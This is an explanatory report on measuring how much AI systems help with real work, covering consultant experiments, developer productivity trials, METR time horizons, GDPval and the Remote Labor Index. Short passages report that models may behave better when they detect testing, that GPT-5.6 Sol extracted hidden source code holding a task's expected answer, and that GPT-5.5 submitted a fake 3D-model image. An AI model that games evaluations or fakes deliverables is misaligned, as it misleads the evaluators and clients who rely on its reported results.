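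About half of the consultants (385) did up to 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful results on this kind of work from simple instructions, so they describe the tasks as inside the frontier. The other 373 got a single business case that the researchers had designed to be outside it.

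| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

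On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, did it 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher. Footwear designers later regraded the answers without knowing who had used AI and found slightly larger gains.

Weaker consultants seem to have gained the most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports improvements of 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half. Part of that gap probably has nothing to do with AI. The figures compare people's scores with AI to their own baseline scores, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next because some of them were unlucky the first time.

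### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers and the firm modeled the outside task on the cases the firm uses in job interviews. Participants received a spreadsheet on a fictional company's brands and notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed how a careful reader would interpret it. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed what the notes implied and recommended the wrong brand. The researchers tested and revised the tasks several times to make sure this one was beyond GPT-4 without human guidance.

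Most consultants without GPT-4 solved the case, and those with it could ignore it. The drop in correct answers therefore means that using GPT-4 led at least 16% of those who would have been right on their own to a wrong answer, and at least 29% in the group that also had the training. Most GPT-4 users still found the right brand, so they must have either rejected GPT-4's answer or guided it to a better one.

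Nobody asked the consultants to predict how well GPT-4 would do. Their behaviour suggests that they misjudged it, since they had good reason to be careful but still followed its answers. The case was meant to be about as complex as the shoe tasks, so consultants relying on human projection would have had no reason to expect GPT-4 to do worse on it.

A manager reading the recommendations would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones. Graders scored the recommendations for coherence without knowing which brand was right. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about one and a half points higher than wrong ones written without it.

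The brief training, a set of videos and documents, raised the quality of the shoe work slightly, by a further 0.18 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But on the business case, the trained consultants were right 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who only had GPT-4. If the training made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large in nearly one experiment in ten. The trained consultants also spent about five minutes less on the case, which fits the idea that the training made them rely on GPT-4 more. Learning to get better answers from an AI system may do little to help people notice when an answer is wrong.

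### What one chosen task can show

The business case shows that skilled, motivated people who follow an AI system can make mistakes they would have avoided alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately looked for a task that would produce such mistakes. If one in 20 of a consultant's tasks were like the business case, a fall of 19 percentage points on those tasks would add about one wrong answer per 100 tasks; if half were, it would add nearly ten. Estimating the actual share would take a random sample of consultants' work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that using a single task is a limitation.

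The researchers chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did well on them, which is the same problem in reverse. These tasks also had no right answer, and graders scored them for qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness. AI improved the presentation of the business case too, even when the recommendation was wrong. Part of the contrast between the two halves may therefore come from what the graders measured.

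The experiment didn't test whether good results on easy tasks make consultants complacent about the hard one, because no consultant did both. Such complacency is plausible, though, given the laboratory finding that beliefs about an AI system carry over from one task to another.

GPT-4's results are now out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring any task inside the frontier, and a case that depends on reading interview notes carefully is a good candidate. The unevenness seems to have lasted longer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, described a model released in November 2026 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good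 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Whether using AI saves time

The cost comparison between checked AI work and human work can also be made in time alone. Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task alone, and *c* minutes to instruct an AI system, wait for it and check the result. If the person redoes the task alone whenever the AI fails, using AI saves time only if its failure rate is below 1 − *c*/*H*.

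If a three-hour reconciliation takes 70 minutes to delegate and check, and a person must redo it whenever the AI fails, delegating saves time on average only if the AI fails less than 61% of the time. If a task takes one minute and asking the AI takes 70 seconds, delegating it wastes time even if the AI never fails.

The second example is close to the findings of *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which come from three studies with 2,691 participants. The studies used 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot, by random assignment.

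Participants expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They predicted their time without AI well (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected to need 43 seconds with AI and needed 86. Just writing the request took 49 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take with AI, even though they copied 41% of the requests straight from the instructions. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without.

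Yu and colleagues also asked participants to imagine help from another participant instead of an AI. Participants expected this to save only about 11 seconds, much less than they expected from AI. Nobody actually worked with a human helper, so the study can't show whether people judge the value of human help any better.

Using a chatbot can also save mental effort. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, participants rated the tasks at 2.36 when they worked alone and 1.74 when they used AI. The difference was smaller than they had expected, but some people may be happy to take ten extra seconds to avoid doing a sum. In another of the studies, participants could choose whether to use AI, and those who worked alone reported slightly less effort than those who used it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people may have chosen to work alone on the tasks they found easy.

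Using the chatbot didn't correct people's expectations. In the third study, participants first did two tasks either alone or with AI, then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were more inclined to think it was faster. People rarely time themselves doing the same task both ways, so experience gives them little chance to notice the mistake. They may also underestimate how often they use AI. One group predicted using it on 33% of tasks, while a separate group that had the choice used it on 47%.

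### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers to test whether people judge time savings better on long tasks in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were large open-source programs whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to.

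Each developer listed real tasks from their work, such as fixing errors and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Together, the developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers.

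| | Change in time per task when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before the tasks | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and needed 119. They misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

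The trial allowed developers to use AI but never required it. Those who could tell when AI would help should have lost no time by having the option, because they could have worked without it when it wouldn't. In the screen recordings that METR examined, developers used AI on 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a delay to make the work easier, but developers also believed that AI had made them faster.

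The developers' skill may have made it harder for AI to save them time. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on tasks the developers knew more about. In the formula, an expert's *H* is small, while the time needed to explain the task and check the result stays much the same. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they left out tests and documentation the projects required. The developers therefore probably misjudged what the AI could do and how long it would take to make its work usable.

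Hours of practice didn't correct the belief either. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Tasks also varied so much in length that a 19% slowdown would be hard to notice without records.

The trial had only 16 developers, so its results are open to dispute. About a quarter of them were faster with AI, as Willison (2025) notes, which led to the objection that the rest hadn't yet learned to use it well. The data support this objection only weakly. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial doesn't rule out benefits from hundreds of hours of practice.

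AI can do better than people expect on standard, self-contained tasks. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance programmers finished such a task 56% faster with an AI coding tool. They had to write a very simple web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in AI models' training data, and they did not have to fit it into a million lines of existing code.

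### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the results.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The interval for the original slowdown, 2% to 39% more time, slightly overlaps the new one for the returning developers. METR (2026) calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

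The main problem is that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, depending on a coin flip. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

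An experiment can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by half on a fifth of them and by 4% on the rest. If developers hold back the first group, METR measures a saving of 4%, when the true average is about 13%.

METR therefore thinks the measured savings are probably too small. This assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial is a reason to be careful about trusting their judgment. But developers can overestimate how much AI helps on every task and still rank the tasks correctly, just as those in the first trial could tell long tasks from short ones.

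Measuring time has also become harder because developers who start an agent and then turn to other work struggle to say how long the first task took them. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI.

The follow-up makes it unwise to quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI, because METR believes developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026. But METR's account of the second trial gives no reason to think developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them, because it doesn't compare their forecasts with measured times.

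### Faster work and more valuable work

More recent figures on time savings are mostly self-reported. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

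AI can save a lot of time on a task without adding much value, because people change what they work on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. But the researcher would never have spent a week on it, and the display may add little to the project. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of people who use coding agents, likewise described much of their use as work outside their usual tasks, including things they would otherwise have put off. They reported saving a median of nine hours a week, but some of those hours may have gone into work they would not have done without AI.

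Respondents in METR's survey may have overstated even the value. Seven of them claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial and corrected, or overcorrected, for it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards people with strong views about AI.

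Counting output has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at the AI company Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the inference. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple answer for every setting.

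METR has since tried an experiment that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes this pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly given either an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without it. Because the researchers chose the task, it also can't show how well people decide which of their own tasks to give to AI.

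## Tests on real tasks with human baselines

An employer can give an AI system a work sample, as it would a job applicant. Several organisations now test AI agents on real work and compare the results with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. Work samples predict people's job performance only moderately, but AI systems are in some ways easier to test, because the employer can test the same agent it plans to use and repeat the test as often as its budget allows.

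The tasks have to resemble the firm's own work more closely than they would in a test for people, though, because success on one task is weaker evidence about the next for an AI system than for a person. AI systems can also typically tell when they are being tested and may then behave better, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR worries mainly about dangerous behaviour that would appear only in real use, but adds that capable models may also adjust how well they do on other tests.

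### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task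 that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This model is close to the ability model, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

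Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. These two figures give a β of 0.86 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Predicted success rate | Time a person would need for the task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 35 seconds |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 20% | 10 hours |

The curve predicts a success rate of about 90% on ten-minute tasks. The example resembles GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when METR first measured it (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

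The 35-second figure comes from the formula, and the data can't support it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If one task in a hundred is unsolvable because of a fault, no agent can score above 99%. To show that the failure rate on a type of task is below 1%, a manager needs about 300 runs of that type without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule, whatever the curve predicts.

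The extrapolation can give strange results for a real model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The formula puts its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds, shorter than the invented agent's, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is six times as long.

This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a March 2026 review of its statistical model, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. With these better results, the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

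### Tasks of equal length

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could have an even chance on each task, or it could always complete half of them and never the others. GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs of a task would have ended the same way for only about 3% of the tasks, instead of two thirds.

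So a manager who knows that a task would take a person two hours still can't tell whether GPT-5 would complete it, because that depends mostly on features of the task that the horizon doesn't measure. "Always" here means six successes in six attempts, which an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would achieve about half the time.

Even on average, a task's length is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose nearly in step with length. The curve in the invented example falls from 97% at two minutes to 77% at thirty, whereas on Fithian's evidence an agent's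 success rate should change little over that range.

METR's experts come to each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so the working time to compare with the horizon is a newcomer's. If a reconciliation takes a newly hired accountant three hours and the person who does it every month one hour, the figure to use is three hours. The number of tasks doesn't change the figure, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

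A time horizon measured on software tasks is little help in predicting how well AI will do at accounting. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### When agents outgrow the test

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes in the new version of the test, although the model had not changed.

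For stronger models, the uncertainty is much larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and Cotra doesn't take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally. Few tasks in the set were hard enough to show where the model stopped succeeding, so a handful of tasks could change the result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

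The human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. METR averages only the successful attempts. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what length of task to delegate.

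In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

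METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR added much longer tasks for this update, but most of the human times are estimates. If these estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours might take a person 10 hours or 160.

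### Work that software can't mark

METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real open-source programs. Software maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions. A manager who relied on the automatic results would expect twice as much usable work as the agent delivers.

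METR's November update included a few tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its research, and staff scored the designs. Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls borderline above the bar, according to Faisal, but staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that developers have improved models in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

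The same gap appears in tasks that AI companies' own staff delegate to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research work inside the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without anyone stepping in 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, by comparison, leading models can complete work that would take a person about a week. The kind of work mattered more than its length. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

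*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons and finds an even larger gap. Horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on another index.

Part of such a gap can come from tasks that an agent would fail at any length. Suppose the invented agent, whose 80% horizon is 24 minutes, moves to a firm where 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must now succeed on 94% of the others, which it does only when they take about five minutes or less. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of five, although the agent is as capable as before. Its 50% horizon falls by only about a third, from 120 minutes to about 80.

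### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses professionals' judgments instead of an automatic check. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial spreadsheet, and completed each task themselves. The AI system receives the same request and files. Other professionals in that occupation then compare the two results without knowing which is the AI's, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

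When GDPval launched, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes its design and July 2026 results. The 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average project was worth about $600. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human graders compare its delivery with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept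 it.

| Agent's model | Share of projects a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 (Manus) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest. But Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other two new models only $50, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms. The new agents also had help from a second agent that inspected each delivery as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. A firm that buys the same model without the second agent may get worse results.

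### Why one test gives 71% and another 16%

GPT-5.2 is older than Fable 5, so progress in AI can't explain why the Remote Labor Index gives the lower figure. The two percentages measure different things. If GDPval compared two equally good professionals whose work tied 20% of the time, each would win or tie 60% of the comparisons. A score of 71% therefore means that graders preferred the AI's work somewhat more often than the professional's. It doesn't mean that 71% of the work was fit to use, because the preferred report may be the better of two poor ones, and the rejected report may still be acceptable. The Remote Labor Index uses the freelancer's delivery as the standard and gives an agent no credit for work that a client wouldn't accept.

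A complete project also gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and the agent does each acceptably 83% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 16% of the time. But length is unlikely to be the main cause, because 新智元 reports that the time a person needs for a project on this index is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, unlike in programming. The fields also differ, since much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to build a 3D model or edit a video and check the result in specialist software.

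Choosing different tasks can lower the score further. On GDPx, a test of demanding work in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, the best model scored just 12%, according to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) in *GDPx*. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and similar tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Choosing by economic share may be wrong for tracking the best models, but neither way of choosing fields produces a set of tasks that matches a law firm's work.

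Partial credit also makes the results look better. In the accounting test, the leading model met more than half of the experts' criteria, but every model got fewer than a quarter of the tasks fully right.

### The same task eight times

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9 to the eighth power) of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. With the same average success rate, the chance is 90% if the agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

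GPT-5's results near its horizon are closer to the second case. Suppose it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest. It would then succeed half the time overall, and would get eight successes in a row on about 33% of the tasks. If it had an even chance on every task, that figure would be only 0.4%. Uneven performance makes an agent more useful here, provided the manager can find out which tasks it always completes.

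Whether a firm needs an agent to succeed on all eight attempts or just one depends on how it will use the agent. Someone who can quickly recognise a good answer can let the agent try eight times and keep the best result, but a reconciliation that runs unattended every month has to be right each time. In the accounting test, agents got far more tasks right at least once than they got right every time. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy.

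Research suggests that people fail at one in 100 to one in 200 trivial tasks. METR drew on this research when it tried a version of its curve that never rises above 99.5%. Someone with a 99.5% success rate has a 61% chance of doing a hundred such tasks without an error. The tests with human baselines can't measure how consistent people are on longer work, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt.

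Testers can easily overestimate an agent's consistency from a few runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding each time it tries a task, so its true chance of three successes in a row is 12.5%. If a tester runs each task three times, cubes the observed success rates and averages them, the result will be 25% on average. This is too high because, after cubing, tasks where the agent was lucky raise the average more than tasks where it was unlucky lower it. Counting the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded gives the correct 12.5% on average.

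### What a firm's own test needs

Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its own regular work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models had to gather context and use tools, and that staff held them to the standards they expect of human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. The test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so it is more useful as an example for other firms to follow than as an estimate of how often AI would succeed.

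The law firm could build a similar test from its past reconciliations. It should draw them at random, because a manager who picks memorable cases will get too many difficult or unusual ones, but add extra tasks from rare types of work that can cause expensive errors. Suppose a fifth of the reconciliations involve foreign currency, and the firm tests 30 of those and 30 in dollars. The agent gets 18 of the first group right and 29 of the second. Its score on the test is 78%, but weighting each group by its share of the firm's work gives an expected success rate of 89%. The separate rates, 60% and 97%, are more useful than either average, even though the 60% is uncertain by almost 20 points in each direction with only 30 tasks.

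The test should include the messy parts of the work that public benchmarks tend to remove. The agent should have the same folders, software and written conventions as it will have on the job, including irrelevant or outdated files. Some requests should omit a necessary fact, so that the correct response is to ask the manager for it. The accounting test didn't cover this situation.

Those files must not include the finished reconciliation for the same month, however, or the agent may copy it. The tasks should also be kept out of the model's training data as far as possible, which is easier with private records than with a public benchmark. A second accountant should check the old answers before the firm uses them, since some will be wrong. When METR enlarged its own test, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring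 was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. Public tests have similar problems. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks and verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

The people who would normally approve the work should grade it, without knowing whether an accountant or the agent did it. They should judge whether the whole result is acceptable and record the type and cost of each error. Using AI to grade can save time, but the firm has to recheck its verdicts against human ones for every new model. On the Remote Labor Index, automatic graders had been adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, but they overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model in one task, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the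 3D model itself.

The firm's accountants should do some of the same tasks with the same files, and their time should be recorded. Without this baseline, a manager who sees the agent get 27 out of 30 tasks right can't know whether the accountants would have got 25 or 30. The accountants' times also show whether the agent saves any time once the time spent checking its results is included.

Running each of the 60 tasks three times would produce 180 reconciliations. Grading them at 20 minutes each would take 60 hours, though runs that end with identical entries and explanations need grading only once. If that is still too much work, the firm can repeat only some of the tasks.

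The firm should test the agent again whenever it changes the model or the instructions, or connects a new program. It should keep some tasks aside for this, because if staff adjust the agent's instructions until it passes the first 60, its results on those 60 will no longer show how it does on tasks they haven't prepared it for.

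## Predicting untested tasks from a profile of abilities

A firm can test an AI agent on past work, but eventually someone will want to delegate a task that the test didn't include. A capability profile, which rates a system on several separate abilities, is meant to help predict how the system will do on such a task. Prunty and colleagues explain the idea with a high jumper. A coach who knows that the jumper can clear two metres can predict failure at three. An 85% success rate on past attempts would not be enough alone to make that prediction, because the rate depends on how high the bar was each time.

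### Measuring the height of the bar

AI test results usually come as percentages, with no record of how demanding each test item was. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents a method called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels") that adds this information afterwards. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

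They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (the task doesn't need this) to 5 or more (a very high level is needed), and gave three example tasks for each level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it contains. The amount of work matters because ten easy sums marked as one question are more likely to contain an error than a single sum, although they require no better arithmetic. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

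On the scales Zhou and colleagues use, each step up should cut the share of people who can do the task to roughly a tenth, but this is only a rule of thumb. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In the test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the person tested has to say where Sally will look for it. By the rule, only about one person in a thousand could pass, yet most children can by the time they start school.

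GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per rubric, with three people rating each item and discussing any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

To profile an AI system, the researchers run it on all the items. For each ability, they plot the system's success rate against the demand level, leaving out items that demand more of another ability, and fit a logistic curve like the one in the ability model. The system's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the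 model's ability would still be 4.3.

A profile can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another, though people describe both as tests of reasoning. Its ability levels in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical item on the first test required levels 2, 1 and 0 in these, while items on the second required about level 4 and sometimes level 5.

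### How accurate the predictions are

To predict how an AI system will do on new items, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on that system's own successes and failures. Its only inputs are the 18 demand levels and the guessing score. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

They compared it with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. One was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained to predict whether another model would succeed. The other used averaged word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

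The table gives the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability of success to an item the system got right than to one it got wrong. The figures are averages over 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
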